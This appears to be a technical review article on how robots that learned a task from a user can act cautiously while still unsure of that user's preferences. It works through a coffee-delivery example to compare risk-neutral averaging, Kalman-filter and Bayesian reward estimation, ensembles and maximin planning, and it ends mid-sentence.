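# Risk-sensitive deployment of learned robot policies under preference uncertainty

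## Robots that must act on incomplete knowledge of what their user wants

Risk-sensitive deployment is a family of methods for running a robot that has learned a task from its user but is still unsure about some of what the user wants. The robot compares its options both by how good each looks on average and by how badly each could turn out if it is wrong about the user's wishes. The methods come from robot learning and borrow from finance, where investors have long weighed average return against risk.

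*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a typical case. A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to its user can already avoid obstacles, but it does not know whether the coffee may pass over the user's laptop or across a table. On one trip, the user pushes the arm away from the laptop. Because the table is close by, the push also moves the arm further from the table. The robot now has good reason to keep clear of the laptop but very little evidence about the table. The user may dislike coffee there, may not care, or may even want the arm to go that way.

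One or two more pushes from the user would probably show the robot what they want. But at some point the user stops teaching, and the robot has to bring the coffee without fully knowing their preferences.

### What teaching leaves open

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) calls it a demonstration when a user teaches a robot by guiding its arm through the whole task, and a correction when the user pushes, pulls or twists the arm to fix part of the motion. Users can also teach by comparison, watching the robot and ranking what it did.

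A correction carries less information than it seems to. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 users and took each one to mean only that the corrected motion was better than the robot's planned motion, not that it was the best the user could imagine. These relative judgements still helped a learning program infer the user's goal, but they leave much about what the user wants uncertain. Pushing a robot's arm is also an imprecise way to express a preference. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) deals with unintended corrections, in which a push changes something the person meant to leave alone.

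Demonstrations also have gaps because people cannot attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a user who shows a robot how to carry a mug but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The data then mislead the robot about that distance, even if they are reliable about the laptop. Their simulated coffee task is close to the one from 2018. An arm carries a cup across a workspace, and the features that matter are the cup's distance to a laptop and to a human, its height above the table and how upright it stays.

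### Policies, weights and hypotheses

A *policy* is the rule a robot uses to pick an action in each situation. Following it produces a *trajectory*, written ξ, the sequence of states the robot passes through. If chance does not affect the motion, choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing a trajectory, and the coffee example below uses trajectories, also called paths.

*Features*, written φ(ξ), are measured quantities of a trajectory that the user may care about, such as how much of it lies above the laptop. The *preference weights* θ give the value the user puts on each feature, with a negative weight for a dislike. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum

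θ·φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₖφₖ(ξ).

Losey and O'Malley use this linear form, as does most of the work that builds on theirs. The form is fairly flexible because a feature may be a complicated function of the robot's surroundings. They also treat θ as constant for a given user, apart from a little noise to account for people who do not know exactly what they want.

The robot never observes θ, so it has a set of *reward hypotheses*, candidate values of θ that each fit the feedback to some degree. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that many different reward functions often explain the same feedback. The *posterior* is the probability the robot gives to each hypothesis after the feedback, and there are several ways to compute it from pushes or demonstrations. Its mean, θ̂ (theta-hat), is the robot's average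 estimate of the weights. Its covariance, P, is a grid of numbers that records how widely the plausible weights spread around that estimate and whether errors in two weights tend to go together. A robot is "unsure" about the table when the table's weight has a large variance in P. This is *preference uncertainty*. *Outcome uncertainty*, the chance that the cup slips on the way, would remain even if the robot knew θ exactly.

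*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the split between teaching and acting as a two-phase game. The human and the robot first take turns acting, and the robot learns from what the human does. In the *deployment* phase, the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about θ. The paper opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. People who rely on a deployed robot are in roughly that position, and the robot's posterior over θ measures how sure they can be of its purpose.

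### Three paths for a cup of coffee

In the coffee story, the push made the robot lean towards avoiding both the laptop and the table, so a cautious robot and one that uses only its best estimate will both stay away from the table. Caution makes a visible difference when the estimate is near zero or favourable and the spread around it is wide. The next example therefore starts before the push, when the robot has learned that the user wants the coffee delivered directly but nothing about the laptop or the table.

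Each path has three features: progress (how directly the coffee gets to the user), laptop (1 if the path crosses over it, 0 if not) and table (likewise). The mean weights are θ̂ = (1, 0, 0). The standard deviation is 0 for progress and 1 for laptop and table, and the errors in the laptop and table weights are uncorrelated, so P has 0, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The robot can take one of three paths.

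| Path | Features (progress, laptop, table) | Average reward | Standard deviation of reward | Reward if the laptop weight is −1 | Reward if the table weight is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, over the laptop | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y, over the table | (0.9, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Z, round both | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last two columns, the other uncertain weight stays at zero. The standard deviations come from the variance of a weighted sum, φ(ξ)ᵀPφ(ξ), which adds up the uncertainty about only the features that the path touches. Z touches neither uncertain feature, so its reward is 0.5 whatever the user prefers.

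X has the highest average reward, but it is risky. If the posterior is a normal distribution, there is about a 31% chance that the laptop weight is below −0.5, in which case the detour Z would serve the user better. There is about a 16% chance that the reward of X is below zero, and about a 47% chance that Y is better than X for the true user.

### Why average reward ignores doubt

A *risk-neutral* robot takes the path with the highest average reward over the posterior. Write E for that average. For any path ξ,

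E[θ·φ(ξ)] = E[θ₁]φ₁(ξ) + … + E[θₖ]φₖ(ξ) = θ̂·φ(ξ).

The first step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because a path's features, such as whether it passes over the laptop, do not depend on what the user wants. In the second step, the mean weights are put back into vector form. P does not appear in the result, so two robots with the same θ̂ rank all paths identically, even if one has had a thousand corrections and the other three.

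In the example, the average rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the risk-neutral robot takes X. If the standard deviation of the laptop weight is raised from 1 to 10, the chance that X is worse than Z increases from 31% to about 48%, and a laptop weight two standard deviations below its mean gives X a reward of −19 instead of −1. The robot still takes X because the average reward of X is still 1.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that a robot's optimal policy in the deployment phase is the one that maximises reward under the mean of its belief about the reward parameter θ. Their theorem extends a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which showed how to derive a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. In their example, a robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple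 is worth 1 − θ. After watching the human make two staples, the robot believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. It therefore acts as though θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples, for an average reward of 75.

A very different belief can have the same mean of 1/6. Suppose the robot thinks there is a five in six chance that the human wants only staples and a one in six chance that the human wants only paperclips. It again makes 90 staples, and the average reward is again 75. But the reward now has a one in six chance of being zero, whereas under the first belief it was at least 60. Making 50 of each would have guaranteed a reward of 50.

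The result also holds when outcomes are random, with the average features of a policy replacing φ(ξ). It holds without linear weights too, if one averages the rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, note that planning for expected reward under a distribution of reward functions is the same as planning with the mean of that distribution. But the result requires that the user give no further feedback. If the user might still react, a path can be worth taking because the reaction would reveal preferences that help on later trips, so the amount of uncertainty matters again.

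### Reasons to want something else

By the theorem, the risk-neutral policy is optimal when policies are judged by average reward. A designer who wants a more cautious robot has to explain what is wrong with that measure.

Some losses are hard to reverse. In *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer writes a reward function for a mobile robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. Because she didn't have lava in mind, every weight for it is equally compatible with the reward she wrote. If the robot's prior favors neither positive nor negative weights, the hypotheses on which lava is good cancel those on which it is terrible. The mean weight is then about zero, like the laptop weight above, so a robot that plans with it has no reason to avoid the lava, even though it could not recover from driving in.

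Risk neutrality needs no special rule for disasters if the robot's posterior is correct, because the mean reward then accounts for them. For example, if the laptop weight has a 2% chance of being −100 and otherwise averages zero, the average reward of X falls from 1 to −1, and the robot avoids the laptop. But a robot's posterior usually rests on a few pushes and a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives practically no probability to a weight of −100. Much of the case for caution is distrust of the posterior where the user's feedback is least informative.

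The other reason is that preference uncertainty does not average out over repeated trips. Suppose the robot makes a hundred deliveries by path X. If the spread in reward came from chance, with a fresh draw on each trip, good and bad trips would largely cancel out. The total would average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the probability of ending up below Z's total of 50 would be less than one in a million. Under preference uncertainty, the user's θ is the same on every trip, so the total is 100 times the value of one trip to that user. Its standard deviation is 100, and the probability of doing worse than Z is still 31%. Without further feedback, a robot that chose the wrong path repeats the mistake every morning. A manufacturer with ten thousand such robots in ten thousand homes would get close to the average reward, but about 3,100 of the households would have been better off with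 the detour every day.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that maximising expected reward is not enough when the variance of the learned reward is large, and that in safety-critical settings uncertain preferences should lead to conservative behaviour or human review. Most practice still relies on the mean. Merker and colleagues, for example, evaluate their learned rewards by checking the true quality of the 20 trajectories that rank highest under the posterior mean. They address uncertainty earlier, by asking the user better questions during teaching.

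In the example, Z is safe, but its average reward is half that of X, and whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare two robots that meet something new. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road should treat it as a hazard and slow down or change lanes, because driving on could be catastrophic. A vacuum cleaner that comes to an unfamiliar floor pattern may misjudge what its owner wants, but the consequences are probably minor, and it would be of little use if it avoided every unfamiliar carpet. They therefore want people to choose the degree of caution for each application, somewhere between planning for the average and planning for the worst plausible preference. Even a self-driving car can be too cautious, since one that considered only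 improbable disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

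## How a robot estimates preferences and how sure it is of them

A simple rule for learning from corrections, the Preference Perceptron, keeps one estimate of the user's weights and no record of how reliable it is. After each correction, the robot compares the features of its planned path ξ with those of the corrected path, ξₕ, and shifts its estimate by the difference:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + η[φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξ)].

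The learning rate η scales the step. With η = 1, a push that lowers the laptop feature from 0.5 to 0.1 and the table feature from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the laptop weight by 0.4 and the table weight by 0.2. The rule only requires the corrected path to be better than the planned one, so the user does not have to show the robot an ideal path.

Losey and O'Malley object that a robot using this rule acts after every correction as if it fully understood the user.

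### A Kalman filter for preferences

Their alternative is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is θ, and each correction is a measurement of it. The filter stores the mean θ̂ and the covariance P, and it needs two models.

The transition model θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + m expresses the assumption that preferences are nearly constant, where the process noise m has mean zero and covariance M.

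The observation model links preferences to corrections by φ(ξₕ) = φ(ξ*(θ)) + n, where ξ*(θ) is the best path for a user with weights θ. The noise n, with covariance N, accounts for the difficulty of steering a robot arm precisely. The filter assumes that the user aims for the best path and misses it by a random amount. This assumption is stronger than the perceptron's, and stronger than Wang and Fitzgerald's assumption that corrections are only improvements.

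The robot then needs to know how strongly the features of the ideal path respond to the weights. The Jacobian H is a grid of these slopes, with the entry in row i and column j giving the change in feature i per unit change in weight j, near the current estimate. From H the robot computes the gain K, and then the new mean and covariance:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

θ̂ ← θ̂ + K[φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξ)]

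P ← (I − KH)(P + M)

I is the identity matrix. The second line is the perceptron's rule with K in place of η. The perceptron uses one step size for every weight, but K makes the steps larger for weights the robot is less sure of.

Suppose the robot estimates a single weight, with P = 1, H = 1, N = 1 and no process noise (M = 0). The gain for the first correction is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so the estimate moves by half of the observed feature difference, and the variance falls to 1/2. For the second correction, the gain is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the variance falls to 1/3. After n corrections, the variance is 1/(n + 1). Three corrections therefore halve the standard deviation, and another twelve halve it again. If the preferences drift a little, with M = 0.1, the variance levels off at about 0.27 however many corrections the user gives.

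If the laptop is at the far end of the room, the best path stays clear of it whether the user likes or dislikes coffee above laptops, so H = 0. The gain is also zero, so neither the estimate nor the variance changes. A robot that received all its corrections in such rooms starts deployment as uncertain about the user's laptop preference as it was before the corrections.

Corrections can also teach the robot about a combination of weights without separating them. Suppose the laptop and the table stand side by side, so that any push changes both features equally and only the sum of the two weights affects the best path. H is then a two-by-two matrix of ones. If both weights start with variance 1 and the noise variance is 1 for each feature, one correction reduces the variance of their sum from 2 to 0.4 but leaves the variance of their difference at 2. Each weight alone then has a variance of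 0.6, and no number of such pushes can bring it below 0.5. The robot learns how the user feels about that part of the room, but not which object is responsible. The off-diagonal entries of P, here −0.4, represent this correlation between the two weight estimates.

The user's correction, φ(ξₕ), appears in the update of θ̂ but not in the update of P. Losey and O'Malley use this property to let the robot predict how much a correction will reduce its uncertainty and choose where to be taught. But two pushes in opposite directions also shrink the variance as much as two that agree, because P measures how much relevant feedback the robot has had, given the noise the designer assumed, and not whether that feedback was consistent.

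The filter needs little computation when there are only a few features, since the matrices are small. Most of the computation goes into finding how the best path depends on the weights. The extended Kalman filter described above approximates that dependence with a straight line. For their simulations, Losey and O'Malley used the unscented Kalman filter instead, which plans paths for several weight vectors around the current estimate.

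The simulated robot carried coffee in 48 environments with different start, laptop and table positions. The simulated user valued one of the two features at +1 and the other at −1, while the robot's initial estimate for each was 0, with a variance of 1. To violate the filter's noise assumption, the user corrected only the point on the path furthest from its intended position, moving it towards that position. Losey and O'Malley ran the perceptron and the filter 100 times each on randomly chosen environments. They set the perceptron's learning rate to the filter's average gain, so that larger steps alone could not explain better results from the filter. A third robot used the filter and also chose its own environments.

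The simulation measured the total absolute error in the weights and the regret summed over all 48 environments, where regret is the reward the robot lost by planning with θ̂ instead of the true θ. Both robots with a filter learned faster than the perceptron on both measures. Choosing the environments helped especially in a second test, where the robot started with a good estimate of one weight (0.9, variance 0.01) and a poor estimate of the other (0, variance 1). The published results are curves without a table of values, and no real people took part. Because both measures evaluate only θ̂, the simulation supports using the filter to learn the mean, but it does not test whether the true weights fall within one standard deviation as often as P implies. The accuracy of P matters more for a robot that will use it to decide how careful to be.

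### Learning from demonstrations

A mean and a covariance describe a single cluster of plausible weights, but feedback can also be consistent with several distinct explanations. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which an expert's behaviour makes sense if any one of three states has a high reward. An average of the three explanations would match none of them, so their method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, keeps the whole distribution over rewards.

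It models the demonstrator as noisily rational, meaning that better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. For a reward hypothesis R, the probability that the user takes action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b, R)).

Q* is the total reward the user can expect after taking the action and then acting as well as possible, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β measures how reliable the user's choices are. At β = 0 they are random, and at a very high β the user almost never makes a mistake. The robot multiplies together the probabilities of all observed actions, then multiplies the result by a prior, which is its belief about the rewards before the demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero for tasks in which few states matter. For adventure games, they used one that links the rewards of neighbouring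 states.

In the coffee example, suppose the user guides the arm along path Y, over the table. Two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand: the user's laptop weight is −1 (they dislike coffee above the laptop) or 0 (they are indifferent). The other weights keep their mean values. For a single choice between whole paths, Q* is the reward of the path. With β = 5, a user who dislikes coffee above the laptop would choose Y with probability 0.87, and an indifferent user with probability 0.36, so the demonstration raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 71%. The same demonstration would raise it to 57% with β = 1 and to 89% with β = 20, so the spread of the posterior depends on an assumption about human error as well as on what the user did.

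*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that computing the posterior exactly is intractable even in the simplest setting. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step, the program proposes a slightly different reward and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well it explains the data compared with the current one. Because Q* assumes optimal behaviour, the program has to know the best policy for every proposed reward. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves time by keeping the last policy and revising it only if the new reward makes some other action better. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses sampling of this general type.

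The result is a list of reward hypotheses instead of a formula. Javed and colleagues point out that reward posteriors usually take this form, whether they come from demonstrations, preferences or a reward function that an engineer wrote. The robot can still compute θ̂ and P from the list, or it can use the list directly and keep the hypotheses separate.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons avoid the repeated planning. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a user prefers path ξⱼ to path ξᵢ as

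P(ξⱼ ≻ ξᵢ | θ) = exp(βθ·φ(ξⱼ)) / [exp(βθ·φ(ξᵢ)) + exp(βθ·φ(ξⱼ))].

The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of these terms. To evaluate a hypothesis, the robot only has to add up the rewards of paths it has already seen. It does not need to know the best path.

Suppose the user prefers path Y, which goes over the table, to path X, which goes over the laptop. With β = 1, the probability of this answer is 0.71 if the laptop weight is −1 and 0.48 if it is 0, so the chance that the user dislikes coffee above the laptop rises from 50% to 60%. But the user may instead like the path over the table. The weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both put Y ahead of X by 0.9, so the robot could not distinguish them however often it repeated the question. The difference matters if something blocks Y, because X is worth 0 to a user with the first weights and 1 to a user with the second, while the detour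 Z is worth 0.5 to both.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this likelihood to learn Atari games from video. Its method, Bayesian REX, first trains a neural network to turn each screen into 64 features, using tasks such as predicting the next screen or which action the player took. It then freezes the network and samples only the weights on those features. Because the features of each demonstration never change, the program can add them up once and reuse the totals for every hypothesis. With 66 comparisons, it drew 100,000 reward hypotheses in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one.

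Bayesian REX is faster, but in small grid worlds Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better when both methods had more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

A robot can also learn little about the scale of the reward from comparisons, because doubling θ and halving β gives the same probabilities. Bayesian REX fixes both β and the length of the weight vector at 1, so the spread of its posterior reflects uncertainty about the relative importance of the features but not about how much the user cares overall. Relative importance is enough to rank paths under one hypothesis. But a robot that averages over hypotheses or looks for the worst one also compares losses across hypotheses, so its answer depends on the scale chosen for each.

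The Atari results show that the spread can reveal a bad policy that would be chosen on its mean reward alone. In *Beam Rider*, a policy that did nothing had a higher average reward under the posterior than any of four partly trained players, 102.5 against at most 57.6, although its true score was zero. It survived for a very long time, and the learned reward seems to have given it small amounts of credit along the way. The fifth percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557, while all four players had positive values.

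In *Breakout* the same check worked less well. A policy that never released the ball, and so scored nothing, had a fifth percentile of 1.0, slightly better than the weakest real player's 0.5. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, by far the best, but its fifth percentile was −370. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the comparisons contained no evidence about play at that level. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked example from each of the two policies, the good one's fifth percentile rose to 289 and the idle one's fell to −13.5. A wide spread showed that the behaviour was unlike anything in the data, but not whether it was bad. The comparisons came from the true game scores, so they contained none of the errors a person would make, and Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the preferences are accurate and the features good.

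### Ensembles of reward networks

If the reward is a large neural network with no simple set of weights on top, sampling its posterior is difficult. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The networks should give similar rewards where the comparisons provide enough information, but their rewards can differ elsewhere. The robot uses the average reward as its estimate and the spread as its measure of uncertainty.

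Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a rougher measure of uncertainty than a posterior. Networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake, and the amount of disagreement depends on how they were trained. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tests each network on newly collected preferences and resets those that perform poorly, partly to keep the ensemble diverse enough for its disagreement to indicate uncertainty.

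Computation and storage grow with the number of networks. For language models, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences and needed about 90 GB to store them. A common way to save computation, described in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), is to share most of one network and give it several output layers. Many systems use neither method. *RewardUQ* (2026), also about language models, notes that the standard reward model gives each answer a single value and does not account for uncertainty from limited data.

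People can also disagree with each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among annotators separately from disagreement among its networks, and calls the first "preference uncertainty". This differs from a robot's uncertainty about one user's preferences. If half of a household wants the coffee carried over the table and the other half does not, more data could make all the networks agree on a compromise that suits nobody.

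Recent robot learning mostly uses ensemble disagreement to explore. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot arms with ensembles for the reward, the physics and long-term value. While the robot can still get answers to comparisons, its planner adds a bonus for uncertainty, which favours the paths it has learned least about. The method uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence to separate uncertainty about the reward from noise. Once the budget of comparisons runs out, the robot switches to a learned policy trained to maximise the average value estimate, along with some randomness in its actions. This policy does not use the robot's estimate of its uncertainty about the reward, although deployment would be the time to use it for caution. In these experiments, a program with access to the true reward answered the comparisons.

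### Priors from vision-language models

The methods above start with little information about what people usually want, so the user has to provide nearly all of it. But most people would guess that a robot should not carry coffee over a laptop. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, contain a lot of this everyday knowledge.

In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule to estimate how risky it is to bring one object near another. They got a prior by asking ChatGPT to rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). They then recorded seven short videos of a person moving objects around a table and measured how far apart the person kept them. They trained a small network on these distances to predict the likelihood, which is the probability that two objects in a safe arrangement are closer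 together than some distance d. The safety score for a pair at distance d is the prior multiplied by this likelihood.

If the language model gives a pair a prior of zero, the product is zero no matter what the person in the video did. Chen and colleagues found that this made the robot too conservative, so they weaken the prior as the distance grows. At half a metre, a prior of zero becomes about 0.22.

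In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated the riskiness of the resulting paths. A planner using the risk estimates got the best rating 134 times out of 224. A human operator steering by remote control got it 62 times, and two learned policies trained on about 30 demonstrations got it 13 and 14 times. The planner and the human operator got one of the two best ratings almost equally often, 196 and 191 times. The planner seems to match what people in general consider careful.

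This method calls its score a posterior, but the score is a single number for each pair of objects and distance. A middle score may mean that the pair is moderately risky or that the evidence is poor, and the robot cannot tell which. The score also doesn't represent the possibility that a particular user is happy to have coffee above the laptop. A designer could use the language model's rating as the starting mean in a Kalman filter, but would still have to choose a variance for it. In the one-weight example, a starting variance of 0.25 instead of 1 reduces the gain of the first push from 0.5 to 0.2. A designer who trusts the rating more would choose a smaller variance, and a user with unusual preferences would then have to correct the robot more to override the rating.

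A vision-language model can also replace the user in teaching the robot. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri and Kawada (2026) have such a model rank several outcomes from images, then learn a reward from the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. This saves people a lot of effort. But a posterior built from these rankings would describe uncertainty about the vision-language model's judgement, and it could become very narrow without any input from the user.

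### What large robot policies keep track of

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and an instruction and produce movements directly. Researchers have proposed several uncertainty measures for these models since 2025, but they mostly concern actions rather than preferences. A model typically assigns probabilities to possible next actions and, as *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes, executes the most likely one. *AWARE* (2026) uses entropy to measure how spread out the action predictions are. *SURE* (2026) models uncertainty about the position, rotation and timing of movements.

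Entropy is popular partly because the alternatives take too much computation. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) says that ensembles and Bayesian methods are often impractical for models of this size. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) aims to estimate epistemic uncertainty about the network's parameters, not about preferences, to detect when the robot may be about to fail.

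Uncertainty about actions is a poor guide to uncertainty about preferences. Suppose half of the demonstrations in a model's training data carry the cup to the left of a vase and half to the right. The entropy of the model's actions is then high, although the user may not care which side the robot chooses. If every demonstration carries the cup across the table, the entropy is close to zero, even if the user dislikes that route. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a trained estimate of action uncertainty was better than entropy for deciding when to hand control to an expert. But that too is an estimate of whether the robot can carry out the task, and a robot may be able to carry coffee over a laptop when the user doesn't want it to.

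People's preferences usually enter these models during training. *NORA-1.5* (2025) scores possible actions with a reward model and adjusts the policy to favour the better ones, using methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse examples. *JevVLA* (2026) trains an add-on network on outcomes, corrections and demonstrations. Neither procedure requires a distribution over what the user might want, so a robot that needs one for deployment would have to get it from a separate reward model of the kinds described above.

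## Planning for the worst plausible preference

A robot that has several reward hypotheses can plan for the least favourable one. For each path, it finds the hypothesis that gives the path its lowest reward, and it then takes the path whose lowest reward is highest. This rule is *maximin*:

ξ = arg max_ξ min_γ γ·φ(ξ), with γ in Γ.

Γ is the set of hypotheses the robot considers, and γ is one vector of weights from that set. The formula does not include the hypotheses' probabilities, so a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true affects the choice as much as one with a 50% chance. The robot's caution therefore depends on which hypotheses the designer includes in Γ.

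Maximin does not require a posterior over rewards, which is why Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose it in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume only that the true reward lies in a *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that fits the feedback. For each available choice, they compute the largest loss under any reward in the set, then pick the choice for which this loss is smallest. This smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback was for the task. If it is too large, careful planning cannot reduce it, so the robot needs more feedback or its designer has to accept a weaker guarantee.

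### One standard deviation either way

Losey and O'Malley build Γ from the mean and covariance that the Kalman filter holds when teaching ends. For k weights, they use 2k + 1 hypotheses:

γ₀ = θ̂

γᵢ = θ̂ + (√P)ᵢ and γₖ₊ᵢ = θ̂ − (√P)ᵢ, for i = 1, …, k.

(√P)ᵢ is column i of √P, a matrix that gives P when multiplied by its own transpose. If the errors in the weights are uncorrelated, each column moves a single weight by one standard deviation. The set stays small as features are added. Ten weights give 21 hypotheses, whereas every combination of high and low values would give 1,024.

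The coffee example has three weights and so seven hypotheses. The robot is certain of the progress weight, so two of the seven are the same as the mean, leaving five distinct hypotheses.

| Hypothesis (progress, laptop, table) | X, over the laptop | Y, over the table | Z, round both | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 (X) |
| Laptop good (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 (X) |
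| Laptop bad (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 (Y) |
| Table good (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 (Y) |
| Table bad (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 (X) |
| Lowest reward of the path | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | |

Maximin chooses Z, which is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis. The robot gives up half of X's average reward to raise its lowest reward from 0 to 0.5. If the standard deviation of the laptop and table weights is s instead of 1, the lowest reward of X is 1 − s, so maximin chooses X when s is below 0.5.

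Losey and O'Malley also define a risk-seeking robot, which takes the path with the highest best-case reward across the hypotheses in Γ. In the example it takes X, which has the highest reward if the user likes coffee above the laptop.

### A shortcut that changes the answer

Maximin nests one optimisation inside another. A planner for an arm with many joints can already get stuck on a path that is only better than its close neighbours, and Losey and O'Malley expected the nesting to make this worse. They therefore reversed the order:

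γ* = arg min_γ max_ξ γ·φ(ξ).

The robot plans the best path for each hypothesis separately. It then picks the hypothesis whose best path earns the least and follows that path. This takes only 2k + 1 ordinary planning runs.

In the example, the lowest value in the last column is 0.9, for the user who dislikes coffee above the laptop. The shortcut therefore makes the robot plan for this user and take path Y, which passes over the table. But if the user dislikes coffee above the table instead, Y earns −0.1, the lowest worst case of the three paths.

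The shortcut could not have picked Z, because the reversed rule always ends with a path that is optimal for one of the hypotheses. Z is second best under the two unfavourable hypotheses and best under none. More uncertainty does not help, since the shortcut picks Y for any s above 0.1. At s = 10, the worst case of Y is −9.1, while Z is still worth 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli criticise most reward-learning methods for a similar step. These methods select one reward from the feasible set and plan for it as if it were true, without estimating the loss if another reward in the set is correct. The shortcut selects its hypothesis more carefully but then also ignores the others.

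The two orders are related by the max-min inequality:

max_ξ min_γ γ·φ(ξ) ≤ min_γ max_ξ γ·φ(ξ).

A path's lowest reward across the hypotheses is at most its reward under any one hypothesis, which is at most the best reward any path can earn under that hypothesis. The left side therefore cannot exceed the right. In the example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.9, so a robot that treats 0.9 as a guaranteed reward is too optimistic.

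The two sides are equal if some path is the best one for a hypothesis that is also the worst one for that path. This happens in the original coffee story, where the user has already pushed the arm away from the laptop. Suppose the robot is certain that the laptop weight is −1, while the table weight still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best achievable reward is lowest under "table bad", where the best path is Z, with a reward of 0.5. Maximin also chooses Z. The shortcut works here because only one of the two direct routes is in doubt.

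John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives a more general condition. The values agree if the robot may choose between paths at random and if Γ also contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages does not change maximin's answer, because a path's reward under an average of two hypotheses lies between its rewards under each, but it does change the shortcut's answer. One of the averages is (1, −0.55, −0.45), which describes a user who mildly dislikes coffee above both objects. X and Y are then worth 0.45 each and Z is worth 0.5. No hypothesis in the enlarged set has a lower best reward, so the shortcut would take Z. However, it would have to search a continuous range of hypotheses instead of a short list. The robot could also lose its protection in a tie. Under (1, −0.5, −0.5), X and Z both earn 0.5, and the robot might break the tie in favour of X.

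Losey and O'Malley illustrate the shortcut with drawings of simulated paths. With little uncertainty, the cautious path is almost the same as the risk-neutral one. With more uncertainty, the cautious robot reduces its contact with the laptop and the table, while the risk-seeking robot increases it. In a third drawing, the robot is sure about the laptop but not about the table. They report no performance numbers for deployment. The drawings show that the shortcut can produce careful paths, but not how often it does or how far those paths are from the maximin ones.

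### Doubts that add up

Even in the correct order, the 2k + 1 hypotheses don't include a user who dislikes coffee above both the laptop and the table, because with uncorrelated errors they change only one weight at a time. Suppose a fourth path, W, passes over a corner of each object and has the features (1, 0.4, 0.4). Its lowest reward over the five hypotheses is 0.6, so maximin ranks it above Z. A user with a weight of −1 for both objects would get a reward of only 0.2 from it.

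An ellipsoid around the mean includes such combinations. It contains all weights of the form θ̂ + √P u, where u is any vector of length at most κ. The reward of a path is then θ̂·φ(ξ) + u·(√P)ᵀφ(ξ), and it is lowest when u points exactly against (√P)ᵀφ(ξ). The worst case is therefore

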